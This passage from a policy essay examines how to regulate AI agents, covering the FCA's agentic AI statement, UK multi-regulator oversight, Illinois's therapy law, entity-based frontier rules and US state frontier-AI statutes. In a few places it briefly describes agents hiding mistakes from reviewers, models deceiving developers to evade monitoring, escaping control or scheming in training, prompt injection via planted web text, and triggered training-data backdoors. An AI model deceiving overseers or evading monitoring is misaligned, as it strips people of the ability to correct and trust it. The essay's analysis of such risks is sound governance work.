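On 24 November 2026, the FCA applied this framework to agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA was mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions "at speed and scale". The companies behind these agents must identify which of those activities need authorisation.

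The FCA said that payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice may require authorisation. "Authorised information services" presumably refers to businesses that collect a customer's account data from different banks. Financial promotions come under a different section of the Act, which generally stops unauthorised businesses from inviting people to invest unless an authorised firm has approved the message. An agent that pressed the woman to buy a fund might cause legal trouble for its provider even if what it told her fell short of advice.

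Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the FCA told technology companies that describing a business as a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament sets the boundary of what needs it. This follows from section 19, whose general prohibition has no exception for software companies. A company's description of itself also doesn't affect whether its agent recommended a fund.

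Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later. The FCA acknowledged that large language models make the legal questions harder because they draw on personalised context. Suppose a user tells an app in March that she is buying a house, then asks it in June which funds are popular. If the app uses what she said in March to shape its answer, it may be making a personal recommendation, even though her question was general and nobody at the company planned to offer advice. A company running a robo-adviser at least decides which questions go in the questionnaire.

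Authorised firms remain responsible whether they build an agent themselves or buy it from a supplier. Almost a year before the FCA's 2026 statement, its Jessica Rusu said in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the regulator would apply its senior managers rules and the Consumer Duty to agents. The 2026 statement made the expectations more practical. According to Albu, a firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its agent has, the risks the agent creates, and the controls it needs both in real time and under stress. The firm must also consider whether its own systems and those of its commercial partners can keep running.

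Firms should also prepare for agents that their customers bring along. The woman's bank may receive a payment order from software it didn't build. It needs to know that it is dealing with an agent, what she has agreed to, what the agent may do, and how she can get help when something goes wrong. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept such orders, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liability they would take on. These duties protect her to some extent even when the agent's maker has no licence.

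The FCA expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models produce, and to back them with operational safeguards. A disclaimer alone would do little for an unlicensed provider, because if its agent has told a customer to buy a particular fund, adding "this is not advice" doesn't undo the recommendation. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on 30 November the FCA added that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and gave firms examples of good and poor practice.

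None of this changed the regulatory perimeter. The statement explained how existing law may apply, but it left each company to work out whether its own product needs a licence, which is hard when the product changes with every update. The FCA plans to keep assessing these services as they develop and offers help with testing through its AI Lab. It also intends to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, for which Stan found no date. Mills had gone further and asked the government to examine whether general-purpose models should come under the FCA's rules.

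### Several regulators for one agent

The FCA's statement followed a joint one on 30 October 2026 by the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the FCA, the CMA, the Information Commission, which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) concerns personal AI agents, which individuals use to run errands. The regulators were preparing for these agents to become common in the UK. The statement covers the work each regulator had under way, how they would continue to collaborate, and how existing laws and regulations apply. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to the Chancellor and other ministers about this shared work and what the regulators expect of companies bringing such agents to market.

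The savings errand shows why it took four regulators. The FCA is concerned with the recommendation and the payment. The CMA would be concerned if the provider advertised the agent as able to find the best deal in the country when it looked at only six companies. The Information Commission would want to know what the agent did with her bank statements. Ofcom may also have a role. The law firm Ashurst points out that an agent which retrieves information from many websites and presents it to the user could count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content, such as fraud. A company that set out to build a shopping assistant could therefore end up running a regulated search service because of what the assistant does.

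A company with one product may therefore have to deal with four regulators, whose demands can conflict. The forum can't settle disputes between them. It is voluntary, makes no rules and takes no enforcement decisions (Rijo, 2026, in *DRCF*). In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended giving it a legal footing and the power to resolve conflicts between its members. The government refused the following March, arguing that such a body might confuse the regulators' independence and accountability. Supporters of activity-based rules can fairly reply that each of the four already understands its own subject, while a new AI regulator would have to learn about pensions, advertising and data protection from scratch. But the overlap is still a burden, and a heavier one for a start-up than for Meta.

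An early test came when Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November, the same day as the FCA's statement. The CMA (2026) announced that Muse is subject to the same consumer protection rules as any other product. Meta must give customers clear information that does not mislead them, offer fair terms, and let customers easily control what the agent can access and how much it does on its own. Meta had told the CMA about its plans some weeks earlier, and it made its terms and conditions fairer after their discussions.

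This required no new statute, and the changes came before launch. But consumer law has no licensing stage, so Meta could have launched without the CMA's approval. Meta is a large company with a lot to lose from a public dispute. A smaller or more distant developer might have published its agent and waited to see whether anyone objected.

### A therapy law in Illinois

The approach also works outside finance. In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which regulates therapy, defined as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. No individual, company or other entity may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

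The Act also limits what licensed therapists can do with AI. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for support such as preparing notes, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. If they record or transcribe sessions for this purpose, they need the client's written consent. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

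Unlike the UK's rule on investment advice, the Illinois ban applies whether or not the operator is running a business. Anyone who put a free therapy agent online as a hobby for people in Illinois would break the law just as a company would. The hobbyist's savings agent falls outside the FCA's remit because the UK rule covers only advice given as a business, and an activity-based rule doesn't have to include that limit.

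Illinois is also much stricter than the UK about who may carry on the activity. An AI company can apply to the FCA for permission to give investment advice through an agent, but it can't get a licence to offer AI therapy in Illinois, because only human professionals can hold one. If researchers found that an AI therapist helped patients more than a waiting list did, the legislature would have to change the law before a company could offer it. The Act's restrictions on licensed therapists also apply only to their use of AI, so they aren't technology-neutral, unlike the UK's definition of advice.

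The Act doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The boundary will be hardest to draw for chatbots that people use as companions, because an app can avoid the word "therapy" and still talk a lonely person through depression every evening.

### Checking before anyone is hurt

Critics can object that regulators would enforce rules on activities too late, usually after an agent had broken them. The agent could give the same bad recommendation to 100,000 people before a regulator heard about the first one. A requirement that developers test their models would apply earlier.

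The reply is that authorisation also applies early, because a start-up that wants to offer the savings agent must apply before it serves its first customer. The FCA can ask how the agent chooses funds, what happens when a customer gives inconsistent answers, and which manager is accountable for the results. It can refuse the application or limit the permission, for example to a small range of simple funds. Illinois likewise requires therapists to have a licence before they see patients.

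This is a good answer for financial advice and therapy, where a legislature has already required permission, but a weaker one for harms such as computer break-ins, where there is no such requirement.

Even in finance, the early check covers only the companies that apply. A developer that wrongly decides its app only gives information can launch it without applying, and the FCA would have to discover the problem afterwards. Carrying on a regulated activity without permission is a crime, so a company with assets and a reputation has a strong reason to ask first, but someone abroad with neither has less reason to.

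Authorisation also doesn't require officials to test every version of the agent. A company could gain permission in January and switch to a different model in March. It would still have to make suitable recommendations, and the FCA could still supervise it, but customers could use the new model before any official had examined it. At the start, the FCA mostly checks the company itself, including its money, managers and systems. The company has to apply because it offers advice, but the protection that follows depends heavily on how well the company is run.

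## The case for regulating the organisation behind the agent

An AI company can run an agent on its own research computers for months before any customer uses it. The agent might write the company's code or help to train its next model. The FCA's rules and the Illinois therapy law don't apply to this work, because the agent isn't advising anyone or moving anyone's savings. If the agent has learned to hide its mistakes from the people who check its work, only the company can notice.

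Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote their July 2025 paper with dangers like this in mind. The paper covers only "frontier" systems, the most advanced ones, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce and which, by their count, five to ten American firms develop. It leaves out specialised software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces. They think the chief task of a frontier law, at least for now, is to help the government and the public find out how large the risks are, so they are wary of any rule that works only if lawmakers already know this.

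### Their objections to rules on uses

Some of the worst dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, develop during training, before any rule on uses applies, and users can seldom detect them later. Users may even be the victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it makes little sense to make users responsible for managing the risk that an agent will blackmail them.

Lawmakers who regulate by use must also predict which uses will be dangerous. That is hard when a model can do many kinds of work, and most lawmakers are generalists with little time to study AI.

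Rules on how AI is used can also burden harmless users. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is the Texas bill HB 1709, which they think could have required paperwork from ordinary businesses for trivial uses of AI. They expect such laws to push decisions about AI up to senior managers. But new technology usually brings benefits through many people trying it out in their own work, a point they take from Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread through economies. A rule on the right way to use a tool also tends to preserve whatever lawmakers currently think is normal.

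The argument about training is the strongest of these. The argument about burden is strong against a law that covers any important decision made with AI, but much weaker against a narrow rule such as the UK's on investment advice. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses may need their own rules, and they note that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. They object to making rules for particular uses the starting point for regulating frontier AI.

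### Why a computing threshold goes out of date

Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 computing operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters meant the threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies, which are common in law, but they think this one is getting worse.

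In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released a model called o1. Much of its skill came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and from extra computing time spent on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold for training compute. Such a threshold doesn't measure the computing a model uses when it answers, or how many copies work together, although a hundred small models together might be as dangerous as one big one.

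The computing used in training is also hard to measure. Developers use models to write artificial training data, and it isn't clear whether that computing should count. Training runs crash and restart from a saved point, so some of the work is done twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all its everyday use might count as training. A company might also use a large model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a small model below the limit. It is unclear whether the small model should be covered because of the large one. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to settle them differently, and companies to arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

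Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, explain that the rule uses computing as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk, so it can fail to serve its purpose at either step. They say lawmakers still choose it because others can check the amount of computing, and a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know early whether the law will apply.

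The drafting of SB 1047 shows how hard such a definition is to get right. The version the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, which would have included new models that reached that level with less computation. The final version dropped that test and added the $100 million cost requirement, which would have exempted models that had become cheap to train.

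Laws more often use computing, revenue or spending as the test than performance, though performance seems more natural. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It also acknowledges that a measure that works today may not work in a year, which helps explain why laws tend to use the other tests.

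Instead of relying on proxies, lawmakers could regulate any model with a dangerous trait, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan would be very cautious about this for now. Experts disagree about how to measure such traits, and companies would have a good reason not to test for them if finding one led to regulation.

### Banks, medicines and a billion dollars

Financial products can also change faster than medicines. Drug development is slow and works in much the same way from year to year, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Agents are more like financial products, because a developer can update the model behind them at any time.

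Ball and Ramakrishnan add that widely used AI could pose a risk to the whole economy, as a large bank does. An attacker might plant text on a web page that hijacks any agent that reads it, or slip material into the training data that makes the model malfunction when it later receives a signal. Either attack could disrupt businesses everywhere at once, even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon. Safety then depends on constant monitoring, mostly by the company that runs the system.

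This version of the banking comparison doesn't depend on leverage or depositors, so it still holds despite the differences between banks and AI companies described earlier. But it mainly supports ongoing supervision and doesn't show which companies to supervise. Banking regulators can identify banks by their licences, whereas legislators have to invent a test for AI developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test counts what a person or organisation spent on AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend in the current one. The work must involve training models on large, varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of reasoning across many fields at least as well as a typical human. Because plans count, the law could reach a new company before it finished its first big model. They offer the wording only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another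 sum, count only spending on computing, or combine the two.

Supporters of regulating the organisation behind the agent see several advantages over a computing threshold. Frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models. A legislator who can't judge a training method can still understand a budget. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets the few officials who understand the technology concentrate on a few companies.

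All this is plausible, but Ball and Ramakrishnan hold the two thresholds to different standards. They fault the 10^26 line because nobody has shown that danger begins there, but they don't show that it begins at $1 billion either. The better argument for the spending test is that lawmakers would need to revise it less often.

### From disclosure to inspection

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered companies should have to do, and they warn that they may disagree with each other about it. The lightest option they describe would require a company to disclose how it trains and tests its systems, guards against sabotage and uses its models internally, and to report when a risky capability seems to have emerged.

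A stricter law could require the company to write and follow risk management plans, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors for its most dangerous decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse only "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind".

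Ball and Ramakrishnan's design would change even simple disclosure. Under a model-based law, a company reports when it releases a new model. But developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and give them new tools, and it is hard to say which of these changes produces a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report regularly on everything it is training, storing or running, and also whenever it makes a major decision that could add a lot of capability or risk. They suggest the same approach for "model specs", the documents that set out how a developer's AI should behave. Every public system would need an up-to-date spec, and the company could decide what counts as a new model.

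### Three state laws with a mixed trigger

No state has adopted the spending test, but three have passed laws that apply partly because of the kind of organisation involved. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a group of experts, and the legislature based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

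New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

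The key definitions are almost identical in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner.

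| Rule | Part of the trigger about the model | Part of the trigger about the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | None |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315: basic duties | More than 10^26 operations | None, beyond having trained the model or started to |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315: full duties | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
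| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | No threshold, but the research must aim at broadly capable models | Spending above $1 billion a year on that research |

The choice between revenue and spending affects which companies are covered. Under a revenue test, a supermarket chain that trained one huge model would count as large because of its grocery sales. A start-up with no product that spent $2 billion on AI research would escape the full duties, though the sample law would cover it. None of the three state laws covers a company that keeps every model below 10^26 operations, whatever it earns or spends.

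New York moved towards regulating the organisation when it amended its RAISE Act. The Act originally required more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment replaced the computing test for a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster explain in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

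Ball and Ramakrishnan had discussed laws that use a model threshold to impose duties on a whole company. They called this a sensible intermediate step that would keep some of the drawbacks of measuring computation. The statutes settle one question they raised by counting the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they don't mention synthetic data or failed training runs. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify them and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply.

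### What the state laws require

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which all three states define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

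The part of these laws about acting without oversight fits agents well. An agent that stole $1,100 from each of a million accounts in one incident would be well over the laws' threshold. But the laws don't help the woman who lost £6,000 on an unsuitable fund, whichever company offered her the agent. They also place no duties on a hobbyist who builds an agent on a downloaded model, unless the hobbyist has trained a frontier model.

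Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

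Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in how outsiders check the company.

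| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure of owners to the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
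| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The ownership statement works somewhat like a registration. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing one, and these companies pay the cost of administering the law. New York has put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office has already opened registration, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and can add reporting requirements without a new statute.

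Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because the same companies operate across the country. The laws may standardise paperwork, but it is less clear how much safety they guarantee, because each company writes its own framework. The statutes list the topics a framework must cover but set no minimum level of safety, so a company could comply by making modest promises and keeping them. Even the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, and need not judge whether its promises were good enough.

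The penalties also have a gap. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. This is true of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, a version printed before final passage.

### Inside the company

The state laws go furthest beyond activity-based rules when a company uses its own models. In these laws, "deploy" means making a model available to someone else, so an agent that stays on the company's research computers never triggers a release report. A large frontier developer must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change. The developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around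 human oversight.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that owns a very capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but someone who used them together might get a capable agent with dangerous knowledge. Regulators who examined each model separately would miss this, much as regulators who examined only individual loans would miss the danger in a bank's balance sheet.

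Security also concerns the whole organisation. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, will ignore any requirement to get the FCA's permission before using them. The state laws require a large developer to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. The statutory list doesn't mention training methods, so it goes less far than Ball and Ramakrishnan's own example, in which a foreign power steals a secret method for training powerful models.

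Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that a company could fail to vet its staff and hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. None of the three laws requires background checks. They address insider threats indirectly, through security provisions and, in California and Illinois, protections for employees who report dangers. A large developer in those states must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, update them monthly on any investigation, and normally share the reports with its directors every quarter. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to send confidential reports through an existing state portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

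Rules for governance are harder to write. Suppose a company quietly abolishes the committee that can stop a risky release. If the committee appears in the published framework and its removal is a material change, the company has 30 days to publish and justify the change. But if the company never mentioned the committee, the public may never find out. The Illinois audit should help, since the auditor must assess whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority.

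Activity-based rules can address some of this. The FCA looks at an authorised firm's managers and systems, so a bank that offers an agent already faces questions about its staff and governance. But the developer that supplies the bank's model may need no authorisation, and the bank can't vet another company's employees.

### Size as a stand-in for danger

A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds something dangerous, yet cover a large one that spends $1 billion on research that harms nobody. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the small company. They imagine a future in which models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. A high threshold would then miss most of the organisations that make those models.

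Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules. The most advanced systems may bring new kinds of danger, such as a capable agent that schemes against its developers during training, and may make familiar dangers worse. If only a manageable number of smaller firms made the other risky models, a second entity-based law might cover them too. If almost anyone could make them, the options would be much worse. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would at least invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with help from frontier AI, but they admit they have no very good answer.

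The reply shows that rules for the largest developers may be necessary, but not that they are sufficient. The California Legislature took a similar position in SB 53, which says that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that activity-based and model-based rules may deserve a larger role than they give them.

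The downside of covering a large but harmless company depends on what the law requires. A company with a $1 billion research budget can easily afford to write a risk summary every three months, but a nuclear-style licence could delay its work for years. Size is therefore a more defensible test for the disclosure duties that the three states have chosen than for the strictest duties on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list.

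## The case for combining the two, and for registering agents

Suppose the woman's bank buys its savings agent from a software company, which built it on an AI developer's model. The developer knows from its tests that the model tends to lose track of facts mentioned early in a long conversation. The bank knows that customers usually begin by saying when they will need their money. The woman explains that she is buying a house next spring and answers questions for half an hour. By then the agent has lost track of the house, and it recommends a fund that could fall by 30%. Neither the developer nor the bank saw the danger, because the developer didn't know how customers begin these conversations and the bank didn't know about the model's weakness.

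Reed and colleagues base their case for regulating suppliers on this kind of split. They follow the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold someone accountable for a risk only if they can both know about it and control it. A bank whose own staff gave the advice could do both. When it uses an agent instead, it has the same legal responsibility, but the developer and the deployer hold much of the knowledge and control, so a rule that binds only one of the three only partly achieves its aim.

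The bank may be unaware of a risk because the supplier has kept it confidential or hasn't noticed it. The risk may also come from the way the model, the software company's tools and the bank's own systems work together, in which case it won't appear until the bank switches the agent on. Disclosure rules can make a supplier reveal the risks it knows about, but not those that nobody has discovered.

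Banks already answer for their employees, who can also surprise them, but Reed and colleagues think agents are harder to predict. An agent can't reliably explain its decisions, and one built by an outside company may be more willing to take risks than the bank is, which the bank may struggle to notice or correct. They still treat agents much like employees, though. They suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would, and they say firms will have to accept that an agent may go rogue, as an employee may.

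The argument therefore supports adding duties for suppliers, but not releasing the bank from its own. The bank decides where the agent works and what it may do, and data protection authorities have refused to treat a system's autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues also warn that a firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can say it didn't know. Requiring developers to warn their customers would make it harder for the bank to claim ignorance, because it would have the warning on file.

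Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI to banks, and it funds the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which supported this research. The main conclusion is hard to dismiss as lobbying because it would put more duties on companies like Microsoft. Two smaller points deserve more caution because they suit the company better. One is that AI suppliers might analyse risks to the financial system in place of the regulator, and the other is that each country should hesitate before extending its own rules to those suppliers.

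### Ways to reach the supplier

Regulators have several ways to reach the companies behind a bank's agent while the bank stays responsible for it.

| Route | Who decides that it applies | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The FCA, through its outsourcing rules | The bank, which passes the terms on to its supplier | Report problems, cooperate with the regulator, give access to data and premises |
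| UK critical third parties regime | The Treasury | Each company the Treasury names | Keep important services running, test them, report incidents |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Three EU financial authorities | Each company the authorities name | Accept direct oversight of technology risks |
| UK designated activities regime | The Treasury | Anyone who carries on the activity | Follow the FCA's rules for that activity |

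### Contract terms

Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm must make sure its supplier discloses anything that could seriously affect its work and cooperates with the regulator. The firm, its auditors and the regulator must also have access to the relevant data and premises. The FCA enforces these rules through the firm, which can't safely buy from a supplier that refuses to comply. According to Reed and colleagues, the rules have led outsourcing companies to offer special terms for financial firms. Nobody has to designate the supplier first, so these terms can bind an AI developer as soon as a bank outsources work to it.

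However, Reed and colleagues expect developers to resist making promises about agents, because the main risk is that an agent will do something nobody expected. Developers also want to protect their trade secrets. Even a willing developer can only answer the questions a bank thinks to ask, and a small bank has little bargaining power over a company whose model much of the industry wants.

Reed and colleagues reply that regulators could publish guidance on what firms should find out from their suppliers. Suppliers wouldn't have to comply, but they would find it harder to refuse if every bank asked for the same things. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those models. That information is generic, since a developer can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in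 London. But even a generic warning might have helped the woman. A bank that knew about the model's poor memory could have made the agent ask her again how soon she would need the money, just before recommending a fund.

### Critical suppliers

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has watched the financial industry's reliance on outside suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that relying on a few cloud and other providers could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains how the government chooses which suppliers to designate. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence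 in it. It must consider how important the services are and how many and what types of firms use them.

The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. It then consults the company, which normally has three months to respond. The Treasury expects to decide within another three months, and it issues its decision as a public regulation, which Parliament neither debates nor approves.

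The regime combines the two approaches. The Treasury names a whole company, as an entity-based rule would, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to UK finance. The company needn't sell any financial services, so the regime can cover suppliers that fit neither of the options BIS economists proposed for big tech companies.

A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated firms. It must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with different kinds of disruption, practise handling incidents, and keep regulators and its financial customers informed during a major incident. Designation differs from authorisation. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced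 by Treasury* (2026), the oversight covers only the resilience of the company's services, and financial firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers.

By the end of November 2026 the Treasury had designated nine companies as critical third parties, and none of them was mainly an AI developer. The first four designations took effect on 13 July and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These five supply products such as investment software, market data and payment systems.

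Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out AI models through their clouds. Whether the regulators oversee those models depends on which services the Treasury and the regulators treat as important for each company. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, though two of the three model families behind most agents are theirs. A committee of MPs had recommended that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Reed and colleagues had expected major AI providers to join by the end of 2026. They think every large model supplier will become a candidate once financial firms depend on its models. That may not take long. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third-party AI had reached 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, *Third-party AI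 reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities jointly designate critical technology suppliers, and they have designated 19. One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each company and can demand information, inspect it and recommend changes. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists eight of the companies, including IBM, Orange and the London Stock Exchange Group. None of the eight is mainly an AI developer.

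Designating AI developers would help most with outages, because regulators could find out beforehand how a company planned to recover. It would do much less for the woman with £20,000. A model whose advice ignores house deposits may never have an outage, and the regime doesn't require its developer to make good recommendations possible. Mills notes that the regime currently covers only systemic issues and recommends that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers.

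### Foreign companies and scarce experts

Many of the largest suppliers are American, and Reed and colleagues warn that their home governments may object to British oversight. The British government may want to go further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world and give it broad discretion to inspect them. If thirty countries took similar powers, one developer might face thirty inspections and some contradictory rules.

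This hasn't stopped the UK from overseeing foreign suppliers to finance. The nine companies include Microsoft's Irish subsidiary and Bloomberg L.P., based in New York. Bloomberg's European director responded to the designation by asking for a coherent global approach, and BlackRock said it looked forward to working with the regulators. The UK regulators have also signed an agreement with their EU counterparts to share information. EU law requires critical suppliers from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there within a year, or financial firms may no longer use them.

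Reed and colleagues think overlapping national rules may be manageable in finance, where regulators already coordinate closely, but would be worse for online content, where countries disagree about what to allow. Even in finance, cooperation depends on the supplier's home country having similar regulation. Where it doesn't, they advise the UK to be cautious.

A shortage of experts is probably the more serious problem. To spot a danger to the whole system, officials would have to combine what they learn from hundreds of firms and their suppliers, and understand how the models behave. Reed and colleagues suspect only the big AI companies employ enough people who can do this, so they suggest the law might require those companies to do the analysis. But a developer would then have to tell a regulator if its own best-selling model endangered the banks, and it would have an obvious reason to play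 the danger down.

Mills would build up the regulator instead. He wants the FCA's AI Lab to assess models with help from developers and researchers, and supervisors to have AI tools that look for patterns across many firms. If an update slightly changed a widely used model, for example, each bank might see only a few more complaints than usual, but the FCA could notice the pattern if it saw every bank's complaints together. Somebody would have to pay for this work. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers.

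Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a different answer, "regulatory markets", in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and license private companies to work out how to achieve it. Each AI company would choose one of these licensed regulators and follow its requirements. A private regulator could pay the salaries that experts command. The government would need fewer experts of its own, but still enough to check the regulators' results, because a regulator might attract customers by being lenient.

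### Rules for an activity without a full licence

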